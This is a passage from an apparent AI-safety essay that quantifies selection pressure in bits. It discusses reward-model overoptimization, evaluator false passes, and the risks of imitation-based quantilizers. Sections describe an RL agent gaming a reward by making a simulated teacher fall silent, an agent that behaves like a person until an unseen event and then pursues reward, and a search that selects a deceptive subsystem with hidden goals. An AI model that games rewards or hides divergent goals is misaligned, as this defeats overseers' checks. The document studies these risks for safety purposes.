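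The count of 372 needs some discounting. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counting only full solutions lowers the success rate from 9.3% to 5.9%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, while the Hindustan Times counted 127, or 34%. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

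The next table converts the success rates on several sets of problems into bits.

| Problems | System | Solved | log2(1/success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | 5.3 |
| 492 conjectures on integer sequences | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (8.9%) | 3.5 |
| 68 Erdős conjectures chosen by Bloom | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 (2.9%) | 5.1 |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's unreleased model | 372 (9.3%) | 3.4 |
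| 10 First Proof problems | GPT-6 Astra, tested directly | 7 (70%) | 0.5 |

All these figures are small, but they depend heavily on who chose the problems. The first and third rows look similar even though Bloom picked his set for difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements AlphaProof Nexus resolved come from seven problems, of which it unambiguously settled four. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026 a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated on the easier problems. Any of these systems would have had a higher success rate, and so a lower number of bits, on a set with more easy problems.

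The most famous results are even harder to convert into bits. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks. Its length doesn't measure selection, because nearly all of the text could have been different. The record of failed human attempts gives only a minimum for the selection needed, as it does for any problem people have tried and failed to solve.

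### When training has moved the distribution

Selecting a solution to Problem 74 from Astra's outputs takes less than one bit, but mathematicians had failed to solve the problem. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi had asked whether a graph could be very nearly two-colourable in every finite part and still need infinitely many colours overall, and they suspected that it could. Astra proved, with an elementary argument, that three colours always suffice if the finite parts are close enough to two-colourable. If people had made 1,000 independent failed attempts (an invented number), p for a human attempt would be below 0.3%, so selecting a solution from human attempts would take at least 8.4 bits.

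Whatever the true human figure, a count of attempts must leave out much of the selection. Some of it happened within each attempt, since Astra worked for 5 to 19 hours on each disproof. The rest happened in training. Developers now train language models extensively by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries a problem, a checker marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. So even if the model began as an imitation of people, it is no longer one when it makes the discovery.

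First Proof's results illustrate how improving a model can replace search. In one batch of problems, ProofCouncil solved seven of ten for $3,200. In the next, GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36, about a ninetieth of the cost. The problems were different, and better pretraining may account for part of the change. But someone who estimated selection from the number of attempts would wrongly conclude that people had become more likely to find the solutions, when it was the model that had changed.

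Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones. They compared base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For each problem, they drew k samples and recorded whether any was correct.

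With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of samples, the base models matched and then outperformed them in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 samples per problem. During one training run, the average chance of a correct first answer rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 samples fell.

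Base models given hundreds of tries might reach correct answers by lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. Coding tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

Training in these experiments raised the average success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, a factor of 1.6, or only 0.7 bits, though the rates on individual problems may have changed much more. On a held-out set, Yue and colleagues compared one draw from the trained model with 256 draws from the base model, which allow at most 8 bits of selection by a perfect checker. The 256 draws solved over 40 percentage points more of the problems for all six training algorithms tested.

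*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can carry a model beyond its base. A curriculum presents tasks in a chosen order, usually from easier to harder. The order might matter because training needs successful answers to reinforce. Yue and colleagues' training drew 8 answers per problem. If p, the chance that a single answer succeeds, is one in a million, 8 draws include a success only about 8 times in a million, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. But if practice on easier problems raises p to one in a thousand, 8 draws include a success about 0.8% of the time, and training can begin to work on the hard problem directly.

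Both sides could then be right about different training methods. They may also disagree less than it seems, because what counts as "beyond the base model" depends on how many samples you draw. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many samples, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their tests go up to about 1,000 samples, or ten bits of selection. A solution with a base probability of one in a million would look absent in such a test, and training that made it common would seem to have created it.

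Their other evidence has a similar limit. They measured perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text's tokens are on average, given a model's predictions. Under the base model, the trained models' answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own likelier answers. The comparison covered two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Averaging over tokens can also hide one decisive idea. If a 5,000-token answer contains a single step that the base model would take once in a million times, that step adds 19.9 bits of surprise to the whole answer but raises its perplexity by only about 0.3%.

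The question remains open for discoveries by current models. Yue and colleagues studied small models with fairly short training, and they did not settle whether more training would eventually surpass the base. They also found that distillation, which trains one model on another's reasoning, can expand a model's range. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested. Some of the selection behind such a student happened earlier, during the teacher's training, so a count of the student's attempts would miss it.

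Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, it can apply a lot of selection. Training that raised a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two would apply 18.9 bits, and users would then need two attempts on average. Users who took the trained model as their base distribution would count only about one bit.

### Ten checked stages

Searching in rounds and training on a curriculum both save effort by checking partial progress. In the earlier example of ten insights at 1 in 100 each, recognizing and keeping each one as it appeared cut the search from about 10^20 attempts to about 1,000. A machine whose checker recognizes each correct step gets the same saving, but it still applies the same number of bits of selection as if it had found all ten steps in one draw.

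To find the density ratio, consider one complete ten-step solution x. At each stage the checker discards 99% of the probability and multiplies what remains by 100. The factors multiply across stages:

S(x)/P(x) = 100^10 = 10^20

The logarithm is 66.4 bits, the amount of selection a quantilizer would apply if it found the solution in one stage. Best-of-1,000 uses the same number of draws, but if each draw is a complete attempt, it can apply at most 10 bits and would find this solution about once in 10^17 runs.

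The table divides the same task into different numbers of equally difficult stages.

| Checked stages | Chance of passing each | Average draws | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-20 | 10^20 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 10^-10 | 2 × 10^10 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 66.4 |
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 200 | 66.4 |
| 66 | about 1 in 2 | about 133 | 66.4 |

Checking more often cuts the number of draws by a factor of almost 10^18 without changing the amount of selection. A small number of draws is therefore no evidence of mild optimization, since a system that makes 133 draws may have selected harder than one that makes a billion.

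For a safety budget, the number of stages matters more than the number of draws. Three stages that each keep 1 draw in 100 use 19.9 bits, which fits within the earlier budget of 23.3 bits (for r = 10^-9 and R = 1%). A fourth stage exceeds the budget by bringing the total to 26.6 bits, after only about 400 draws.

Treating the results of the first three stages as a new starting point may not renew the operators' budget. People who begin from those results would need only seven more steps, so p rises to 10^-14, but r may rise too. If all the catastrophic outputs happen to begin with those same three steps, r is now a million times higher, or one in a thousand, and the remaining budget is just 3.3 bits. Similarly, after reinforcement learning, developers can count selection from the trained model's own distribution, but they would have to measure r again because a value measured on human work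 no longer applies to that model.

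## Can the evaluator still recognise a true solution after that much selection?

The conversions from p to bits assumed a perfect evaluator. But when solutions are rare, even an evaluator that makes few mistakes will rank many failures near the top.

Take an evaluator that simply passes or fails each output. Let t be the probability that it passes a true solution and f the probability that it passes a wrong output. A single draw is a passing solution with probability t × p and a passing failure with probability f × (1 − p). The chance that a passing output is a true solution, called the precision, is therefore:

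precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

With t = 1 and f = 10^-3, the evaluator accepts every solution and rejects 99.9% of failures. If p = 10^-6, a million draws contain about one solution and a thousand failures that pass, so the precision is only about 0.1%.

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because true and false passes accumulate in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success probability for a system that makes n draws and returns a random one of those that pass. If w is the chance that a single draw passes, then:

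s = precision × (1 − (1 − w)^n)

The second factor, the chance that at least one draw passes, approaches 1 as n grows, so s approaches the precision but never exceeds it. Iyengar also proves that false passes lower the success probability by at most n × f. An evaluator with f = 10^-3 is therefore nearly as good as one with f = 0 for a search of ten draws, but not for a search of a million.

### Bits of discrimination

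The same arithmetic is simpler in odds. When an output passes, the odds that it is a solution rise by a factor of t/f:

odds after passing = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

The evaluator's discrimination, in bits, is log2(t/f). For small p, reaching even odds takes log2(1/p) bits of discrimination, the same number of bits the search must apply. Reaching 99% probability takes 6.6 more bits. The table assumes p = 10^-6 and t = 1.

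| False-pass rate f | Discrimination, in bits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 10^-5 | 16.6 | 9% |
| 10^-6 | 19.9 | 50% |
| 10^-7 | 23.3 | 91% |
| 10^-8 | 26.6 | 99% |

Rejecting true solutions is a much smaller problem. If t falls from 1 to 0.5, the evaluator loses one bit of discrimination and the search needs twice as many draws.

A weak evaluator also limits the amount of selection. With f = 10^-3, about one draw in a thousand passes, and the system cannot choose among those that do. Each passing output becomes about a thousand times more likely, which is ten bits of selection, even if the system makes a million draws.

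If two evaluators make independent errors, their bits add, so two checks that each have f = 10^-3 give about 20 bits in total. But if the same failures get past both, the second check adds nothing. The number of bits an evaluator can supply depends heavily on the kind of task.

### Proofs and programs

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to f = 0. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call it an oracle verifier because any proof it accepts is guaranteed to be correct.

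However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the problem mathematicians care about. For example, some of the Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved did not clearly settle the original problems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of formal statements contain a loophole that one draw in a thousand exploits, and that each draw has probability p = 10^-6 of proving any one of the others. With 10,000 draws per problem, a system would prove about 1% of the sound statements and exploit nearly all of the loopholes. About half of its results would be worthless, even though Lean had correctly accepted every proof. Someone could catch these errors by reading the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

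Tests for computer programs are less reliable, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. They used its original tests as the evaluator, and treated a program as correct if it also passed the many extra tests in HumanEval+. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

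Iyengar instead measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass. It rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Correct programs pass the original tests by definition, so these rates correspond to 6.1 and 1.7 bits of discrimination.

The two findings are compatible because precision also depends on p. For example, a weak model that is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5% has a precision of 88%, while a strong model that is right 90% of the time with f = 31% has a precision of 97%. But on a problem the strong model almost never solves, p is too low to offset its higher f. If p is one in a million, its precision is about three in a million. Both studies used models now several generations old, and Iyengar's trend suggests that f should be measured again for each new model.

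Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They gave a reward of 1 for returning a correct program, a penalty of up to 8 for returning a wrong one that had passed, and nothing if no program passed. Even when they ignored the expense of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was larger than the reward, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

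The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones and followed naming and commenting instructions less well. A style check might therefore help tell them apart, although selecting for style would probably weaken the link between style and correctness.

### Designs that an experiment can check

For a drug, an alloy or an engine, an experiment can serve as the evaluator, and repeating it can lower f. A laboratory test that passes every compound that works and 1% of those that don't provides 6.6 bits of discrimination. If one compound in a million works, testing a million leaves about 10,000 false passes. Retesting the compounds that pass leaves about 100 false passes, a third round leaves about one, and a fourth raises the precision to about 99%. The three extra rounds take only about 10,000 more tests.

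This works only if the errors are independent. A compound that glows by itself will give a false result every time in a test that measures light. Later rounds therefore need a different method of measurement, preferably one closer to the intended use.

The first round is also very expensive when each design has to be built. If one design in a million works and a laboratory can build only 1,000, it first needs a cheaper evaluator, such as a simulation, to raise the share of working designs to about one in a thousand. The simulation then has to provide about ten bits of discrimination before any experiment. If it systematically gives higher scores to designs that exploit errors in its physics, all 1,000 experiments may fail.

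### Strategies and theories

An economic strategy or a theory of consciousness has no quick test, so someone has to judge it. Researchers can measure how reliable a judge is only on questions with known answers. Iyengar analysed how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so its discrimination was about 0.9 bits.

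A unanimous panel of 23 judges would provide 20 bits if their errors were independent, but a third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of correct answers to 95.5% and of wrong ones to 53.4%, which made acceptance slightly worse at separating the two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking nine verdicts helped, but only by about half a bit.

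Majority voting among the answers is even less suitable for finding breakthroughs, because a solution that appears in only one draw in a million will never win a vote. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model, given enough samples, found a correct answer to 98% of an older set of mathematics problems, but majority voting got only about 43% right.

Current models are probably better judges than those in these tests. But it is unclear how anyone could show that a judge of new theories has f below one in a million, since that would require millions of theories known to be wrong. The judge may also have a low t for exactly the ideas that matter. If people rarely propose an idea because they find it implausible, a judge trained on their opinions will tend to reject it too. For example, a judge that scored Go moves by how natural they looked to experts would have given move 37 a low score.

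### How true quality changes with selection

Many evaluators return a score instead of a verdict. For example, a reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system selects harder for such a score.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because paying people to judge every response would have cost too much. They called its scores the gold reward and treated them as the truth. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used the labels to train and test smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized responses against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with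 the gold model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The fitted curves for the gain in gold reward were:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 5 bits, for example, the responses selected at 20 bits would be no better than ordinary draws, assuming the curve still held. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, then found it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 14 bits.

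The location of the peak depended on the size of the proxy model and the optimization method. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same while β fell as the proxy model grew, so the peak came after more optimization. Reinforcement learning also peaked at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. Increasing the model that wrote the responses from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak, which suggests that its location depended mostly on the evaluator.

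One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. So the gold model was unreliable too, but the experiment can't count such errors because it treats the gold scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

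The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Mroueh explains the square root by proving that if scores are normally distributed under the base distribution, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, with KL in nats. For 20 bits, the limit is about 5.3 standard deviations.

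### How much data an evaluator needs

Gao and colleagues found that evaluators trained on more comparisons withstood more optimization, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that each response has an independent, normally distributed quality. If m comparisons are relevant to the task, they involve at most 2m responses, and the evaluator knows nothing about the quality of any others. Whatever method the system uses, then:

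gain ≤ √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2m))) standard deviations

So for KL divergence to be the limiting factor at 20 bits, an evaluator of this kind needs at least half a million relevant comparisons. That means it must have seen about a million responses to recognise a one-in-a-million response. Each further bit requires about twice as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Still, if quality were really independent, an evaluator could learn nothing about one response from another. An evaluator that understood why some proofs or designs work might need far fewer examples. The experiments also measured average quality on everyday prompts, so we can't tell from them whether such an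 evaluator could recognise a breakthrough.

Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal policy, using the evaluator's average squared error under the base distribution. For a pass-or-fail evaluator with t = 1, this error is approximately f. The bound has two main terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because the system is more likely to draw a good response. The second is about √(n × f), so the bound guarantees nothing once n reaches about 1/f. Finding a solution takes about 1/p draws, so f again has to be well below p.

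Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n loses this much in some cases. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

They propose an alternative that keeps each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. This caps the density ratio at a fixed value, however many samples the system draws, and in their experiments accuracy stayed roughly level instead of falling. But like any such cap, it limits how often the method can find a rare solution.

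### When a few errors are enormous

How much selection a score can withstand also depends on how often it is wrong by a very large amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score U as the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normal distribution.

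Their main theorem is that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution. If the true value is light-tailed, this policy need not have a higher average true value than the base model.

To see why, suppose that errors above x have probability 1/x² (for x of at least 1). An error above a million then has a base probability of 10^-12. Consider a policy that returns such an output once in 100,000 times and an ordinary draw otherwise. Its average error rises by at least 10^6/10^5 = 10. Its KL divergence is approximately:

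KL ≈ 10^-5 × log2(10^-5/10^-12) ≈ 0.0002 bits

All but one in 100,000 of its outputs are ordinary, so the average true value hardly changes. If the error threshold is a billion and all but one in 100 million outputs are ordinary, the score rises by at least as much and the KL divergence is hundreds of times smaller.

This doesn't work with light tails. If errors above x had probability e^-x, returning errors above a million once in 100,000 times would take about 14 bits of KL divergence, because the base distribution would almost never produce them.

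The policy in the heavy-tailed example makes its extreme outputs ten million times more likely, so a cap on the density ratio would rule it out. But heavy tails also affect quantilizers, which keep only outputs that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues analyse this kind of selection, assuming that error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to that of an ordinary draw. If the errors instead have very light tails and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without bound.

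Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a breakthrough is any output in the top one in a million by true value. If the evaluator's errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, a quantilizer with 20 bits of selection returns outputs whose true value averages 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of them are breakthroughs. This rate is much lower than it would be with a perfect proxy, but about 40,000 times higher than it would be without selection.

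If errors above x instead have probability 1/x², the top one in a million scores are those above about 1,000. Nearly all of these come from ordinary outputs with errors of about 1,000, so all 20 bits of selection have gone into selecting errors. Selecting less would give better outputs on average, because at lower scores a high true value still makes a noticeable difference.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. Samples of this size cover only about 15 bits of the tail, and a search for a breakthrough may go further, so they also used an optimization method to find text with unusually high scores. The best text was very improbable. Returning it 1% of the time would take 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average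 reward by less than 0.03.

These tests are reassuring about the two models but don't settle the question for other models. The researchers tested the scores rather than the errors, and they think that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists, and training might not find it. Capping the score prevents this particular failure. A pass-or-fail evaluator has such a cap, so its reliability depends on f instead.

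### If the checker is exact

None of these problems arises if the evaluator passes true solutions and nothing else. With f = 0, every passing output is correct, whether p is one in ten or one in a trillion, so adding bits of selection doesn't make a passing output less likely to be correct. This is a strong argument for using heavy selection to find formal proofs, provided that someone has checked the formal statement and that the output can't exploit a bug in the checker.

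A correct solution can still do harm. Suppose one in a million of the pesticide designs people come up with kills the pest, and one in five of those also kills bees. A design drawn at random then has a one in five million chance of killing both. A system that selects designs using an exact test for killing the pest returns one that also kills bees 20% of the time. A cleverer search method wouldn't change this figure unless it also took bees into account.

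Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a more serious version of this concern in *Embedded Agency*. They note that much optimization consists of finding things we don't understand and testing whether they achieve a goal. If some of these things can pursue goals of their own, the search may select one that passes the test but has different goals from ours. In their example, a subsystem built only to make money might suggest plans that seem to do just that but actually destroy the world to make more.

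A second test can screen for known side effects, and it may need far fewer bits than the first. In the pesticide example, reducing the risk to bees from 20% to 0.1% requires a test that misses at most about 0.4% of the harmful designs, which is about 8 bits of discrimination. So few bits are enough because harmful designs are much more common among the solutions than solutions are among the original draws. For harms nobody has thought to test for, the operators still have to rely on the catastrophe budget.

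## What do selection and conditioning draw out of a learned imitation of people?

Taylor's bound is only as reassuring as the base distribution. In practice, that distribution comes from a model trained on human-written text, so it includes whatever the model does that no person would.

### The contamination floor

Suppose a share e of the model's outputs is not human-like. If H is the distribution of people's outputs and N the distribution of the rest, the model's distribution M is a mixture:

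M(x) = (1 − e) × H(x) + e × N(x)

A quantilizer can make non-human outputs at most 1/q times as common, so they make up at most e/q of what it returns. At q = e, this limit reaches 1. If the proxy ranks every non-human output above every human one, the quantilizer then returns only non-human outputs, and people's good record is no longer evidence about what it will do. A guarantee based on that record therefore covers at most log2(1/e) bits of selection, which is 13.3 bits for e = 10^-4.

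The guarantee weakens well before that point. Operators who tolerate a 1% risk and treat every non-human output as a possible catastrophe need q to be at least 0.01, so they can use at most 6.6 bits of selection.

Treating every non-human output as a possible catastrophe is very cautious. Many such outputs are probably gibberish, like the story that repeated "ru" more than 50 times, and a decent proxy would give them low scores. Suppose people's outputs are catastrophic once in a billion draws and non-human outputs once in a thousand. Then r is 10^-9 + 10^-4 × 10^-3, or about 10^-7, and the budget at R = 1% falls from 23.3 bits to 16.6. Even if only one non-human output in 100,000 were catastrophic, r would be twice the human-only rate of 10^-9, and the budget would be one bit below 23.3.

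Selection with a perfect proxy for correctness can still produce many non-human outputs. Suppose one output in 10,000 is non-human, and that non-human outputs solve a task once in a hundred draws while human-like outputs solve it once in a million. Each group then contributes correct solutions with a total probability of about 10^-6. The proxy passes both kinds equally, so about half of the outputs it selects are non-human.

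Inspecting samples can bound e, just as harmless draws bound r. If 30,000 outputs all look human, e is below 10^-4 with 95% confidence, provided the inspectors can tell human outputs from non-human ones.

### How human-like trained models remain

A brief search found no estimate of e for a current model, but studies of the training data and of models' writing suggest that e may be large, at least for assistants.

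*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched training data for phrases in which a machine describes itself. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not appear in 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of text for pretraining language models. By the rule used above, it occurs less than about once per 128 billion tokens in text of that kind. In post-training data, which developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, the phrase is thousands of times as common as in Dolma, another pretraining collection.

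The frequency of ordinary phrases shifted too. In both pretraining collections, "I don't have time" is three to four times as common as "I don't have access", while in the post-training data "I don't have access" is about seven to nine times as common as "I don't have time". Samples from an assistant therefore come from a distribution in which the default speaker is a machine.

Prompting the assistant to write as a person doesn't always work. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used a model to write messages as human users would, and needed a filter for messages in which the model wrote as itself instead. The filter checks for refusals, self-descriptions, leaked reasoning and stray formatting, so it can't catch a message that reads like a person's but contains an idea no person would have had.

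Subtler differences also remain. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared students' chat messages with messages from current models told to sound like a private group chat. The models' messages used verbs more heavily and had a more varied vocabulary. When they had to pick out the AI's messages, most post-trained models relied on the wrong signs, such as long words and a formal style. Base models, which have had no post-training, mostly relied on these signs less. This may be because post-trained models rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but the researchers couldn't test this. An automatic inspector with the same fault would underestimate e.

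Differences in style matter less than differences in substance, though. A model could overuse verbs and still propose only treatments an oncologist would propose. The operators need to know how often the model proposes something no oncologist would, and these studies didn't measure that.

### Why even an ideal imitator leaves room for inhuman actions

Operators could skip post-training and sample from a base model. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal imitator gives some probability to things people would never do, and that an optimizer can exploit this.

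Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Training heavily penalizes an imitator for giving low probability to something people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never do. Suppose a technician would never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it with probability 0.1%. The technician's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.0014 bits, so by this measure the imitation is excellent. A system that always presses the button has a KL divergence of 10 bits from the imitator, but an infinite KL divergence from the technician.

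Cohen and colleagues show why even plenty of data doesn't teach the imitator that technicians would never press the button in a situation that has never come up. They analyse a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. In their ideal version, the hypotheses are all the behaviours a computer program could generate, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight.

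For any hypothesis about the technician, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts that the technician will do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Since the event hasn't happened, no data so far can favour one over the other. The second hypothesis is a longer program, by some number of bits D, because it must also describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. Its weight is therefore smaller by a factor of 2^D. The same holds for every other hypothesis about the technician, so the imitator assigns the switch to reward-seeking a probability of about 2^-D.

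An agent can then behave like a person until the event occurs and pursue reward afterward. Its KL divergence over its whole lifetime is about D bits. If D were 20 (an invented figure), a KL limit of 20 bits would allow this behavior.

Capping the density ratio doesn't solve this problem. The imitator assigns the behaviour a probability of about 2^-D, so a ratio of 2^D is enough to make it certain, and a quantilizer with q = 2^-D could select it. In the terms used above, e is at least 2^-D.

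More training data helps very little, because D depends on the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and higher scores gave the agent more reward. A built-in limit kept the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to at most 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) over each 256-token conversation.

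With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't reliably silence the student, but it spent nearly all its budget trying, with moderate success.

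Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few silent turns, Mixtral predicts more silence, so staying silent adds little more. A low KL divergence per token is therefore not reassuring. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, silent turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, though they didn't count such conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from Mixtral.

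A silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, but GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred ordinary Mixtral's transcripts to the agents' 85% to 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and that the experiment doesn't confirm their claim that high-reward behaviour is generally simple to describe. The experiment does show that an optimizer can find behaviour that takes few bits of selection to draw from an imitator, even though it is probably very rare among people.

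### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. Suppose a technician chooses repair A 70% of the time and repair B 30% under one hypothesis, and 40% and 60% under another. The imitator then chooses A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

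If the true description of the technician is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the technician would, so it gives zero probability to any action the technician would never take. Any limit on divergence from the imitator then also limits divergence from the technician.

The method, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), keeps a hypothesis only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all hypotheses at least as likely as it. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the starting weight of the true hypothesis, which programmers would have to estimate. The imitator's probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute the ideal version efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse a small collection of models as a substitute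 where a catastrophe is possible.

This caution also makes breakthroughs rarer. If the plausible hypotheses about a chemist give a solution probabilities between 10^-6 and 10^-9, the imitator uses 10^-9. Finding the solution then takes about ten more bits of selection than it would at 10^-6. If any plausible hypothesis gives the solution zero probability, the imitator will never produce it by itself.

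### Conditioning instead of ranking

Operators can prompt for a better author rather than rank many samples. The prompt might describe the author as a leading specialist, or the text as the first page of a paper from ten years in the future. This is called conditioning, because the model predicts what text would follow if the description were true.

If the description, or condition, has probability P(C) under the base distribution, then:

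P(x given C) = P(x and C)/P(C) ≤ P(x)/P(C)

Conditioning on C makes no output more than 1/P(C) times as likely, so it uses at most log2(1/P(C)) bits of selection, the same as a quantilizer with q = P(C). In the earlier example, finding a solution took about 23 bits of selection from the public but only about 10 from specialists. If all the solutions come from specialists, then specialists must make up one in 10,000 of the public, so conditioning on a specialist takes 13.3 bits, which accounts for the difference.

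The prompt greatly reduces computation by replacing about 10,000 draws for each specialist found. But r can also rise by a factor of up to 1/P(C), so the prompt doesn't save any of the safety budget.

Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, described this as a trade-off between power and safety. Asking for a very able biologist may produce one whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Selecting harder still may produce a biologist so able that such a person is unlikely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn therefore doubted that quantilizers make such models much more useful for alignment research.

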